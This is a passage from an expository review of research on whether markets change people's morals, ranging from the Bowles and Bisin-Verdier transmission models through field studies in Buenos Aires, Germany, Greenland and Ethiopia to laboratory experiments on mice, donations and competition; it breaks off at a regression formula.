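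Framing can also change what people think they owe one another. Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau found that custom in Rwanda obliges a family to share inherited land with relatives who are short of land, but not land the family has bought. The Tiv of Nigeria used to trade within separate categories. They traded household goods for household goods and prestige goods for brass rods, and exchanged rights over a woman only for the same rights over another woman. They morally disapproved of exchanges across categories. The categories broke down once general-purpose money gave everything a price. Bowles suggests that choices people first make under a market frame might become habits, but he knew of no evidence that they do.

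Rewards can weaken the motives people already have. Someone may give blood because she thinks it is right, and enjoy making that decision herself, but if a clinic pays her, she is selling her blood instead of giving it. William Upton tested this in 1974 by offering money to some of 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among people with a strong record of giving, those offered money were much less likely to donate. Among people with a weak record, the offer seemed to increase donations, but the difference could have been due to chance. Similarly, Swiss citizens became less willing to accept a nuclear waste facility near their homes when researchers proposed to compensate them. Punishments, deadlines and close supervision can have the same effect, and the wide choice that markets offer may strengthen people's sense of control, so Bowles does not treat this as a case against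 markets in particular.

Institutions also affect which norms survive. Bowles calls a trait "nice" if it benefits the people its holder deals with. Nice traits spread more easily when people meet repeatedly, know each other's reputations, deal mostly with others like themselves, and belong to stable groups that compete with other groups. Brief, anonymous dealings weaken all of these conditions.

Suppose 20 per cent of people are helpers, and helping costs the helper 1 dollar and gives the other person 5. In a town where people meet at random, a helper meets another helper one time in five, so gains 0.20 × 5 − 1 = 0 dollars on average. A non-helper meets helpers just as often and gains 0.20 × 5 = 1 dollar. In a district where people tend to deal with others like themselves, a helper might meet another helper 40 per cent of the time and a non-helper only 15 per cent. A helper then gains 0.40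 × 5 − 1 = 1 dollar and a non-helper 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. If people copy whoever does well, helping spreads in the district and dies out in the town.

Markets do not always work against trust. In Thailand, wholesale rice buyers can check quality on the spot and trade with strangers, while buyers of raw rubber cannot tell its quality at purchase and so rely on sellers they trust. A market's effect on norms therefore depends partly on whether a contract can cover everything the buyer cares about.

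Daily work can shape character well beyond the workplace. Over three decades, the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues studied employed men in the United States, Japan and Poland. Men who decided for themselves how to do their jobs also valued self-direction more in their children and in their leisure, and were less likely to have an authoritarian outlook. Because independent men might simply choose independent jobs, the team also followed people over time, and found that jobs and personality affected each other. Robert Karasek got closer to an experiment by studying Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. In eight of the nine groups he examined, workers whose jobs became more active or more passive changed in the same direction in their leisure and in politics.

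Finally, an institution can change how children learn values. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that a people's livelihood predicted fairly accurately whether parents trained children to comply or to assert themselves. Other studies found that hunter-gatherers stress independence and that more stratified farming societies stress obedience. The philosopher Ernest Gellner argued that large markets then moved part of this training from families to schools. People who trade with strangers across a whole country need a standard language and explicit instructions, which specialists teach better than relatives do. Schooling also changes which adults children spend their days imitating.

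Neighbours influence people's values, as parents and teachers do. Robert Edgerton found that herders in East Africa valued independence more than farmers did, but farmers in a mostly herding tribe valued it almost twice as much as farmers in a mostly farming tribe. Similarly, in the 15 small-scale societies, a person's community predicted their offers better than their own dealings with the market did. In both cases, a study comparing only individuals within one community would miss much of the effect.

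### How fast can a value spread?

According to Bowles, people acquire most preferences much as they acquire an accent, by spending time with others and usually without meaning to. A simple model that goes back to the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier quantifies this process.

Suppose every adult is either a universalist (type a) or a particularist (type b), and a share q of adults are type a. Each adult has one child and tries to pass on their own type. Type a parents succeed with probability d_a and type b parents with probability d_b. If a parent fails, the child copies an adult at random, who is type a with probability q.

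A child of a type a parent therefore becomes type a with probability d_a + (1 − d_a)q. A child of a type b parent becomes type a only if the parent fails and the child then copies a type a adult, which has probability (1 − d_b)q. Weighting the two kinds of family by their numbers gives the next generation's share:

next q = q[d_a + (1 − d_a)q] + (1 − q)(1 − d_b)q

This simplifies to:

change in q = q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b)

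Take q = 0.20, d_a = 0.5 and d_b = 0.3. Children of universalists become universalists with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, and children of particularists with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The new share is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.232, and the formula gives the same answer: 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2. Repeating the step gives these shares:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
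| Share of universalists | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

If a generation lasts 25 years, universalists need about 175 years to grow from a fifth of the population to almost half, even though universalist parents are much better at passing on their values. Change is slowest when a type is rare, because few families are then passing it on.

In this model, an institution changes values by changing how successfully each kind of parent passes them on. If trade gives universalist children better prospects, particularist parents may try less hard to raise children like themselves. An institution can also change whom children copy. Suppose all parents succeed with probability 0.4, so the formula predicts no change. If schools hire so many universalist teachers that 40 per cent of the other adults children copy are universalists, the universalist share still rises from 0.20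 to 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.32 in one generation. Bowles describes a similar process in Nigeria, where competition for advancement spread in the twentieth century and people with a strong drive to achieve rose to leading positions in education, where the young could learn from them.

A flaw in the simple version is that, with fixed probabilities, universalists eventually replace everyone else. Parents with rare values may try harder to pass them on, because their children are unlikely to pick them up elsewhere. Suppose d_a = 0.6(1 − q) and d_b = 0.6q, so that each type tries less as it becomes more common. The two probabilities are equal when q is one half, and the population stays mixed. If a new market then halves the efforts of particularist parents, so that d_b = 0.3q, the universalist share settles at two thirds.

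Bowles's own model adds conformity, the tendency to copy the majority, which can sustain a norm even though its followers earn less. Suppose that conformity gives a norm an advantage equal to its share of the population minus 0.5, and that following the norm costs 0.2 on the same scale. The norm spreads if more than 70 per cent of people follow it and declines if fewer do. If trade raises the cost to 0.4, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, and a norm that 80 per cent follow starts to decline. Values may therefore change little for a long time under an institution and then change fairly quickly.

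### When payment drives out a motive

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked in the White House in the early 1950s, recalled that Friday meetings often ran late and resumed on Saturday morning. Nobody objected, because they all felt the work was important. When the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, the Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes 2012) opens with this story and then surveys fifty experiments on how incentives interact with moral motives.

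Economists usually assume that material incentives and moral motives add up. Suppose 40 of a town's residents clean the beach for nothing, and a small payment would attract another 20. If the motives add up, 60 people will come. But if 30 of the volunteers stay at home because cleaning now feels like badly paid work, only 30 will. Economists call this crowding out. Crowding in is the opposite, where an incentive strengthens a moral motive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found both in the experiments they reviewed, but crowding out was more common. An incentive can still work despite some crowding out. If only 10 volunteers had stayed at home, the payment would have raised the turnout from 40 to 50.

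Crowding out can appear large outside the laboratory. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and began to dock the pay of anyone who took more. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas Day and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. But there was no comparable department that kept the old rule, and the firefighters may also have read the limit as an allowance to use up. Evidence from hospitals is similarly suggestive. In Norway, government fines meant to shorten hospital stays lengthened them, while in England a policy that appealed to managers' shame and pride greatly shortened them.

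Bowles and Polanía-Reyes propose four reasons why an incentive might change motives. It can reveal what the person who sets it thinks of the people it targets, as the sick-leave limit perhaps did in Boston. It can suggest that a situation calls for bargaining rather than kindness. It can make people feel controlled, and it can affect how they learn new preferences over time. People can feel controlled even without a hostile employer. Children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but they helped 40 per cent less after receiving a toy as a reward.

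Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also distinguish two effects that look the same while an incentive is in place. The incentive may bring out one of several motives a person already has, as when someone haggles at a market stall and then buys a round of drinks for friends. They call such preferences state-dependent. The incentive may instead change the person's motives, so that she starts to haggle with her friends. They reserve "endogenous" for preferences changed in this way. Only this second effect would leave someone with different values after the incentive had gone.

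An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which Bowles describes, comes close to testing this. Some groups of five played an ordinary public goods game, in which contributing is generous but costly. Other groups played a version whose rules made it in each player's own interest to contribute everything. After eight rounds, all the groups played the ordinary game for seven more. Among groups that had been allowed to talk, but not among the others, those who had played the self-interested version now contributed significantly less and, according to a questionnaire, were less guided by fairness. The researchers attribute this to the players having had no practice in being fair during the first eight rounds. The effect outlasted the incentive, but the researchers tracked it for only seven rounds.

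### Six weeks of trading

Two teams tested whether contact with a market changes people's politics by giving members of the public financial assets and letting them trade. *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, a preliminary draft by Margalit and Shayo (2017), describes the British experiment. In April 2016 a polling firm emailed 40,000 people an invitation to a study of economic behaviour. Those who completed a survey on economics were also invited to a second survey on social and political questions. The second survey looked different and seemed unrelated, which made it harder for participants to guess which answers the researchers hoped for. A lottery then assigned those who completed both surveys either to invest or to be in the control group.

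The investors could trade with up to 50 pounds over six weeks. Some bought real shares, some traded with imaginary money, and some bought assets that followed the results of baseball teams. More than 60 per cent had never invested in the stock market before. Investing moved people to the right on economic fairness, inequality and the role of luck in success, by 9 to 12 per cent of the distance between Labour and Conservative voters. For those who traded real shares for real money, the shift was 11 to 14 per cent. The effect was small and statistically insignificant for those who used imaginary money, and also insignificant for those who traded baseball assets.

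Share traders were also about 7.5 percentage points more likely than the control group to support letting people invest their national insurance savings, which help to pay for state pensions, in the stock market. This was a rise of almost 31 per cent, which implies support of about 24 per cent in the control group and 32 per cent among traders. The published abstract, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution in *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020), also reports a rightward shift on questions such as merit and personal responsibility.

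Because a lottery decided who traded, this is strong evidence that trading changed people's opinions, but weaker evidence that it changed their values. Someone who has traded shares for six weeks without losing everything may now believe that the stock market is safer than she thought, and so support investing pension money there. Her view of how far luck explains success is also a belief, although her view of how much inequality is fair is closer to a value. Margalit and Shayo measured opinions in the weeks before and after the trading, so these figures show a shift over weeks, not a lasting change of character.

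In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo gave likely voters in Israel Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to trade for up to seven weeks before the 2015 election. This moved votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process. Participants had no direct financial reason to vote one way, but they became more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions for peace. A change in beliefs seems to account for at least part of the effect, and the political shift had nothing to do with taxes or redistribution. What people learn from a market probably depends on what they trade and what threatens its price.

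*Markets and the Making of ‘Modern’ Sensibilities?* (Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that is closer than share trading to the ordinary markets of the small-scale societies. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a local organisation gives people in randomly chosen villages a weekly motorbike taxi ride to the largest market in the city of Kananga, where they can buy and sell goods. Comparing villagers with and without the rides could separate the effect of market access from whatever else makes some villages trade more than others.

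### Land titles in Buenos Aires

A land dispute on the outskirts of Buenos Aires let researchers study a change that lasted for years. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland that they believed belonged to the state. It was privately owned, and the main area that researchers later studied had 13 tracts with different owners. In 1984 the provincial congress passed a law to buy out the owners and give the land to the squatters. Eight owners accepted the compensation and five went to court. Whether a family received a title therefore depended on who owned the land it had settled on, which no family could have known when it chose its plot.

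Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Property Rights and Beliefs*, surveyed a random sample of the plots in early 2003 and focused on 313 households that had arrived before the end of 1985. Families with and without land titles lived side by side and were similar in age, schooling and their parents' schooling, though those without titles had slightly larger plots. The team also asked residents of greater Buenos Aires the same four questions.

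| Share who agree that (%) | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Greater Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can succeed on their own | 32.2 | 43.9 | 44 |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 73.7 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| One can trust other people | 29.5 | 41.3 | 47.6 |

On three of the four questions, squatters with titles answered much more like the general population than squatters without titles did. The exception was the question about effort, on which untitled squatters already agreed with the general population. On a scale from 0 to 4 that counts answers favourable to markets, families without titles scored 1.84, families with titles 2.30 and the general population 2.34. The estimated effect hardly changed when the researchers controlled for income, schooling and house size, so wealth alone does not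 seem to explain it. They also corrected for families who had a right to a title but did not get one, for example because they had moved away or failed to complete the paperwork.

At the time of the survey, some titles were about 13 years old and others about five, and the team could not detect a difference between their effects. The opinions therefore seem to have changed within about five years and lasted at least another eight. But the families still had their titles, so the study is not evidence of whether the opinions would last if the families lost them.

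Most of these questions are also about how the world works. Di Tella and his colleagues distinguish such beliefs from values, which concern how things ought to be. A family whose home depends on a lawsuit may have good reason to think that nobody succeeds alone and that strangers are untrustworthy. Receiving a title improves the family's circumstances and may change those beliefs without changing its idea of what people owe one another. The study shows that property rights change opinions that matter to a market economy, but it is not good evidence that they change morality.

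### East Germany after reunification

Germany provides the best evidence on how long such opinions last after an institution has gone. East Germans lived under communism and West Germans under capitalism for about four decades. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) compared the two groups after reunification in 1990, using a large household survey. In 1997 and 2002, the survey asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care, and for the financial security of families. The possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces".

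Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans wanted more from the state than West Germans did, even after allowing for economic self-interest. Depending on the question, East Germans in 1997 were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say that responsibility should lie mainly or wholly with the state. The gap was wider among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and the researchers estimated that it would take one to two generations to close.

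When the same questions were asked again in 2017, the gap was closing more slowly. On support for the sick, it had shrunk by only 1.5 points in 15 years, to 9.8 points. At that pace it would take another 98 years to close. Most of the narrowing after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones in the survey. On unemployment, the gap fell by 6.8 points in the full sample but by only 0.5 points among the 2,327 people who had answered in all three years. The East Germans who changed their minds seem mostly to have done so in the first decade or so after reunification. West Germans also moved towards favouring state support over the two decades, so the two sides did not simply converge on the old Western position.

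The division of Germany was an imperfect experiment because East and West already differed in some ways, and many people, probably including many who disliked communism, left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. The survey first asked these questions in 1997, seven years after reunification, when unemployment in the East was high. Allowing for regional unemployment reduces the estimated gap that year by roughly a quarter to a third. Differences that existed before the division less easily explain why the gap is larger among older people, although older workers may also have suffered more when the Eastern economy collapsed.

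Communism was more than an economic institution, so even if it caused the gap, the cause may not have been economic. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, raises the possibility that schools produced the gap by teaching the virtues of communism. People who grew up with guaranteed work and free care might also have come to expect them without being taught to. The survey cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot fully separate values from beliefs, because a person may want the state to pay pensions either on principle or because she does not trust private insurers.

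The children provide a test of whether parents pass these views on. Researchers study the children of immigrants for the same reason, because what their parents pass on differs from what their surroundings teach. In 2017 the survey included about 870 people born between 1990 and 1999, who were too young to remember the East German state. Those with at least one parent from the East were more likely than others to think that the state should support families and the old. They leaned the same way on the other three questions, but those differences could have been due to chance. Being born in the East themselves made no detectable difference. The sample is small, and most people with Eastern parents were also born in the East, which makes the two influences hard to separate. But the result fits the transmission model, in which parents can keep a value going after the institution that produced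 it has gone.

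## Do markets cause moral change, and in which direction?

Markets probably cause some moral change, but its direction seems to depend on whom a person's conduct affects. People who have long lived with markets tend to treat strangers more honestly and more evenly than people who have not. In laboratory markets, however, many people agree to trades that harm a third party, including some who would refuse to cause that harm if deciding alone.

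Suppose people in a valley with a weekly market treat strangers better than people in the next valley, which has no market. Trading at the market may have taught them to deal fairly, or traders may have chosen the valley because its people already kept their word. Or a road may have brought in both the traders and a school that teaches fairness, in which case closing the market would not make people less fair. More than one of these explanations can be true, since fair dealing attracts trade and trade may reward fair dealing.

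The answer also matters for a common defence of markets, that they give people what they want. Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and morality*, trace to Adam Smith the objection that this defence is circular if markets produced those wants.

### Markets in folktales

The experiments in 15 small-scale societies covered too few places to separate these explanations. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, instead used the folktales of 943 pre-industrial peoples. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued 2,564 motifs, short texts that each sum up a story, an image or a lesson, and recorded which peoples tell them. The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Xue then searched the motifs for concepts such as "money", counting a concept as present if a motif contained the word itself or one of its 50 most closely related terms.

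Enke's measure of markets is the share of 30 concepts related to trade or money, such as "market" and "profit", that appear in a people's folklore. If a people's tales mention six of the 30, it scores 20 per cent. He compared these scores with a smaller set of ethnographic records and found that peoples with high scores did tend to trade with other communities or use money. He measured morality in four ways:

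- prosociality: concepts such as "sharing" and "helping", minus concepts such as "selfish"
- trust: the share of concepts about trust between people that appear in the tales
- universalism: concepts such as "justice" and "tolerance", relative to group concepts such as "family" and "obedience"
- moral emotions: how often guilt, shame and anger appear

Enke adjusted for the number of motifs, because a people with a large recorded folklore will mention more of everything, and he compared peoples only with others on the same continent. A people whose market score is one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average) scores 0.29 standard deviations higher on prosociality, 0.40 on universalism, 0.41 on trust and 0.44 on moral emotions. To address Galton's problem, he used margins of error that allow for similarity among peoples with related languages,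 and all four estimates are still clearly different from zero. But the links are loose. After adjusting for continent and number of motifs, markets account for about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in universalism and 14 per cent in moral emotions.

He then compared only peoples who live less than 100 kilometres apart, since such neighbours usually share a climate and much of their history. Markets were still correlated with all four moral measures, which makes it less likely that geography produced both. The comparison cannot show which came first, because a fair-minded people could attract more trade than its neighbours.

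The method also counts concepts without recording whether a tale praises or condemns them, as Enke acknowledges, and no choice of comparison can remove this weakness. Suppose a people distrusts merchants and tells many stories about a trader who cheats a widow until a judge makes him pay. Those stories mention money, trust and justice, so the people scores high on both markets and morality, although the lesson may be to avoid traders. Because the market and moral scores come from the same tales, a single popular plot can raise both.

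Enke partly answers the objection that markets merely stand in for modernisation. He built a similar index for education from 24 words such as "school" and "teacher". Peoples whose tales mention education more scored higher on prosociality but lower on universalism, and education was not associated with trust or moral emotions. The salience of legal and political institutions was also associated with lower universalism. So universalist words do not accompany every sign of a complex society.

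### What an instrument must satisfy

To find out whether markets came first, Enke used instrumental variables, which change how much people are exposed to markets but have no other connection with their morality. The lottery that decided which British participants could trade shares was an ideal instrument, because it affected their opinions only by letting them trade. Such lotteries are rare in history, so economists look for accidents of geography that affected people's exposure to markets.

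A valid instrument must change market exposure, which researchers can check, and it must affect morality only through markets, which they can argue for but cannot prove. If both conditions hold, the effect of markets on morality is the instrument's effect on morality divided by its effect on market exposure.

Suppose peoples near old trade routes score 0.5 higher on markets than peoples far away, and 0.2 higher on universalism. If the routes affected universalism only by bringing trade, the effect of markets is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Now suppose the routes also brought a religion that raised universalism by another 0.4. The difference in universalism is then 0.6, and the same calculation gives 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, three times the true effect. The smaller the difference in markets, the more the religion's effect would inflate the estimate.

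Enke used two instruments for his market measure. One is how close a people lived to trade routes that existed before the years 600 and 1700. The other is ecological diversity, because a forest people has more to exchange with neighbouring herders than with another forest people. Both predict the measure, and the F-statistic for their combined strength was between 10.4 and 13.4, above the conventional minimum of 10.

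| Moral measure | Plain estimate | Instrumented estimate | Instrumented, within the same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosociality | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| Trust | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Universalism | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| Moral emotions | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.16 |

Nearly all the instrumented estimates are larger than the plain ones. Enke concludes that part of the link is an effect of markets on morality, though he calls the evidence tentative. He describes the results as very similar when he compares only peoples within the same present-day country, but this overstates the similarity for trust, where the estimate falls to 0.25 and could easily be due to chance.

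Noise in the market measure could explain why the instrumented estimates are larger, since noise pulls a plain estimate towards zero and a valid instrument corrects for this. But all four comparisons use the same market measure, so noise should shrink all four plain estimates in about the same proportion. The plain estimate is 71 per cent of the instrumented one for trust (0.41 / 0.58) but only 30 per cent for universalism (0.40 / 1.32). The margins of error are wide, so chance may account for some of the gap. The gap could also arise if trade routes or varied terrain affected universalism by some path other than markets.

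Religion is an obvious alternative explanation for the link between trade and morality. Enke took his distances to trade routes from a study of how trade and geography helped to spread Islam. He also found that belief in a moralising god correlates with all four of his moral measures, which he took as a sign that the measures work. The controls he lists for the trade-route estimates cover livelihood, education and distance from the equator, but not religion. If merchants spread the religion, its moral influence might count as an effect of trade, but a different one from learning fairness by buying and selling.

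Enke acknowledges that peoples with an open outlook may also have moved towards the routes. Ecological diversity is less open to this objection, since few peoples would choose varied terrain for moral reasons. Each instrument gives similar results when used alone, and a statistical test found no disagreement between them. But they could still both be wrong, for example if travelling preachers followed the merchants to both kinds of place.

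### Hunters and wage earners in Greenland

*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) reports a study of 543 people in 13 villages across Greenland, where some people make their living through the market while their neighbours still get much of theirs from hunting, fishing and personal exchange. Comparing people within one village removes differences between places, such as weather, shops and local leaders.

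The participants did a die-roll task in which higher reports paid them more. In some versions, a low report benefited someone else, either from the player's own community or from an outside group. In a description reprinted in *Apropos Grønland* (2022), on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, the economist Alex Tabarrok says that people exposed to markets were honest and the traditional villagers cheated. His summary is too blunt for a task that measures honesty only at the group level. Market participants also discriminated less between their own community and outsiders, according to a summary by Lund University.

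The Greenland result differs from the findings among the Tsimane of Bolivia, where a person's own wage work did not predict offers. One reason may be that the Greenland study measured honesty and the Tsimane study measured sharing.

However, nobody assigned the Greenlanders their occupations, so selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose a village has 100 adults, half of whom never cheat, and 50 paid jobs, with everyone else hunting. If employers can tell who is reliable and give 40 of the jobs to people who never cheat, 80 per cent of the wage earners never cheat, compared with 20 per cent of the hunters, even though the market has not changed anybody. People who are comfortable with outsiders may also be more willing to take work that involves them. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco therefore describe their main finding as an association.

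### Garrison markets in Ethiopia

Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, a working paper revised in August 2025, uses the location of historical garrisons to get around selection. After the Ethiopian emperor Menelik defeated the Arsi Oromo, he garrisoned strategic sites in their territory. Markets grew up around the garrisons, although nobody had chosen the sites for trade. The markets are held twice a week, according to *Markets and Rules of Cooperation*, an earlier summary of the project, and the groups around them have the same ancestry, religion and occupation.

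Rustagi compares people who belong to the same clan and go to the same market but live at different distances from it. Those who live further away visit less often. He finds that distance has a large effect, and that exposure to a market strengthens civic values and leads groups to make more rules against opportunism.

Rustagi suggests this happens because the Arsi mostly trade livestock. A buyer cannot easily tell whether a cow is sick, and the state is too weak to punish a seller who lies. People far from a market solve this by trading within their own social network, where they know who is honest, so they have little need for general rules that cover strangers. People near a market trade with strangers and need such rules for the trade to work. Bowles's rubber buyers in Thailand faced the same problem and relied on sellers they already trusted, whereas living near a market seems to have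 pushed the Arsi towards general rules.

Because the market sites were chosen for military reasons, fair-minded clans probably did not attract the markets. But people who live near a market also live near a former garrison, and perhaps near officials, roads and settlers from elsewhere, any of which could have changed local norms without trade. Fair-minded families might also have moved closer to the market later. Comparing people within the same clan removes differences in ancestry, but it does not rule out either possibility.

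Enke (2024), in *Morality and political economy from the vantage point of economics*, reviews the folklore, Greenland and Ethiopian studies and judges that none of their causal strategies is airtight, but that the evidence broadly supports the view that markets foster universalism. This seems right, mainly because the studies have different weaknesses. Preachers on trade routes might explain the folklore result, but not why wage earners in one Greenlandic village behave differently from hunters. Employers' choices about whom to hire might explain that difference, but not the effect of distance from an Ethiopian market. The studies' agreement is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because they measure size on scales that cannot be compared.

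### The price of a mouse

The best-known evidence against markets is *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave students in a Bonn laboratory a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus animals from research laboratories, which would otherwise have killed them, and the students watched a video of mice dying in gas. Some students chose between 10 euros and the mouse. Others bargained as buyers and sellers over how to split 20 euros, and if they agreed on a split, the mouse died.

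*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports that 45.9 per cent of participants would let a mouse die for 10 euros when they decided alone, compared with 75.9 per cent in a market. Falk and Szech concluded from this difference that markets erode moral values. They also took falling prices as a sign of erosion, since sellers were accepting less and less for a mouse's life. Later work by Matthias Sutter and colleagues showed that prices in such markets can fall without any change in morals.

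Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found another flaw in Falk and Szech's design. The students who decided alone chose once, while those in the market played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech recorded the lowest price each person accepted in any round. Suppose a student has a 10 per cent chance of taking 10 euros in each round. The chance that he takes it at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. He would look much less moral in the market even if the market had no effect on him.

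Bartling and colleagues therefore ran four versions of the experiment, with and without a market and with one round or ten. Instead of killing a mouse, students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs and so cancel a 60-franc donation that paid for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. To check that this was a moral choice, the researchers asked 62 other students how most people would rate taking the money, and 61 expected disapproval. Like Falk and Szech, they found less moral behaviour in ten rounds of trading than in a single choice made alone. But in their published 2023 paper, they attribute this difference to repetition, not to the market.

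This retest removes much of the support for Falk and Szech's conclusion, though it does not show that markets are harmless. In both experiments, each person could trade at most once per round, with one or a few partners. Either side could save the mouse or the patient by refusing to trade, whereas in most real markets one person's refusal makes little difference.

### When someone else would do it anyway

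Ziegler and colleagues (their paper appeared in 2024) tested what happens when refusing is pointless. Participants traded for profit, and each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Some participants made the choice alone, as often as others traded, which removed the flaw that Bartling and colleagues had identified. There were three kinds of market:

- each trader could exchange one unit per round
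- each trader could exchange three units, in a market three times as large, so that one person's refusal still reduced the total
- each trader could supply or buy everything in the market, so that others could make any trade that one person refused

Trade in all three markets rose above the level that people's solitary choices implied. In the first two, it rose only partway to the level that wholly selfish people would produce, which is some evidence against the finding by Bartling and colleagues that repetition explains everything. In the third, where traders were replaceable, trade was statistically indistinguishable from that selfish level. In that market, 83 per cent of participants tried to make trades with tiny profits and comparatively large harm, compared with 16 per cent in the one-unit market and 32 per cent in the three-unit market.

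Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few unscrupulous people could account for all the harmful trades by grouping people with similar, middling moral preferences and telling them so. The market eroded conduct just as much. In further sessions, participants who were told that many others had traded in earlier sessions traded more. The main cause therefore seems to be the thought that someone else would make the trade anyway, which Ziegler and colleagues call the replacement logic. Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 used the same reasoning about arms sales, arguing that if Britain stopped supplying weapons, someone else would step in.

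Participants still thought the trades were inappropriate. They rated trading as slightly less inappropriate than taking the money alone, and their ratings were about the same in all three markets, even though they behaved far worse in one of them. The harm was mainly that people complied less with a norm they still held. If this holds outside the laboratory, a market can make people act badly without changing their values much, and regulation that changes the situation might restore better conduct.

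People also differ in whether they trade at all. Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) ran a large experiment with a varied sample of the German population, in which trading caused real harm outside the laboratory. Most participants refused to trade. A significant share of buyers and sellers based their decision on what others did. Whether people act morally in a market may therefore depend partly on how many others they expect to do so.

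### Forty-five experiments on competition

Competition is only one feature of markets, but critics since Marx have blamed it most. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They had chosen 50 teams at random from the 95 that submitted a design, but five did not deliver working software. They randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the designs. Each team had published its analysis plan in advance, so no team could drop an unwelcome result unnoticed.

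In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores. In the competitive version, they earned a bonus for reporting a higher score than a rival. The experimenters used exaggeration as the measure of immorality. In another design, participants moved sliders on a screen, and the best of 25 could win 10 pounds. Participants then chose how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

Huber and colleagues found that competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 standard deviations. A typical person under competition behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of the group without it. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.14, so the effect is probably not zero. They found no clear effect among the half of the designs that other teams rated highest.

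Results varied across the designs much more than chance would produce. Four designs found a clear negative effect and one a clear positive effect. How a team defined morality or set up the contest explained little of the variation. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about three in ten reasonable designs would find that competition improves behaviour, even with unlimited participants. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment, including Falk and Szech's.

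One team noticed that the average might hide a difference between winners and losers. In its experiment, people who lost a number-guessing game became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while winners did not change (Medical Xpress, 2023). The team had not planned this comparison, and nobody had repeated it at the time. If the result holds, the harm comes from losing, and a market's effect on morals would depend on how many people lose in it.

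The participants all competed online against strangers for small sums. Huber and colleagues warn that results might differ in laboratories, in the field or among people who know each other. A shopkeeper who may lose her livelihood to a rival has much more reason to cheat than these participants did, but she also has a reputation to protect.

### Tournaments in richer and poorer countries

Chen and Reinhart (2024), in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*, report a May 2009 experiment in which the effect of competition differed between countries. They hired 180 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to copy out paragraphs of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, machine-translated into Tagalog. Half earned 10 cents per paragraph. The other half competed in groups of three, in which the most accurate worker earned 30 cents per paragraph and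 the others earned nothing.

Afterwards, each worker judged one of two moral dilemmas. In one, they could divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. In the other, they could stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge to his death. Philosophers call a judgement utilitarian if it favours the fewest deaths, and deontological if it rests on a duty, such as a duty not to kill. In both groups, 83 per cent approved of diverting the trolley. But 47 per cent of workers paid by the paragraph approved of pushing the man, compared with 13 per cent of those in the tournament.

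This does not show that competition made anyone more moral, because the two theories disagree about whether pushing the man is wrong. The experiment also compares two ways of paying people, both used in markets. In a separate control group, whose members copied one paragraph and then judged the dilemma, between 21 and 25 per cent approved of pushing. Being paid by the paragraph for longer therefore seems to have changed people's judgments at least as much as competing did, although the groups are small.

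Chen and Reinhart report that the effect of competition reverses with the income of a worker's country. In poorer countries, tournaments made workers more deontological, and in richer countries less. They suggest that competition feels unfair where it is unfamiliar, and that bad feelings make people judge by rules. Their simplest estimate of how the tournament changes the share of utilitarian choices is:

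change = −1.137 + 0.102 × ln(income per head)

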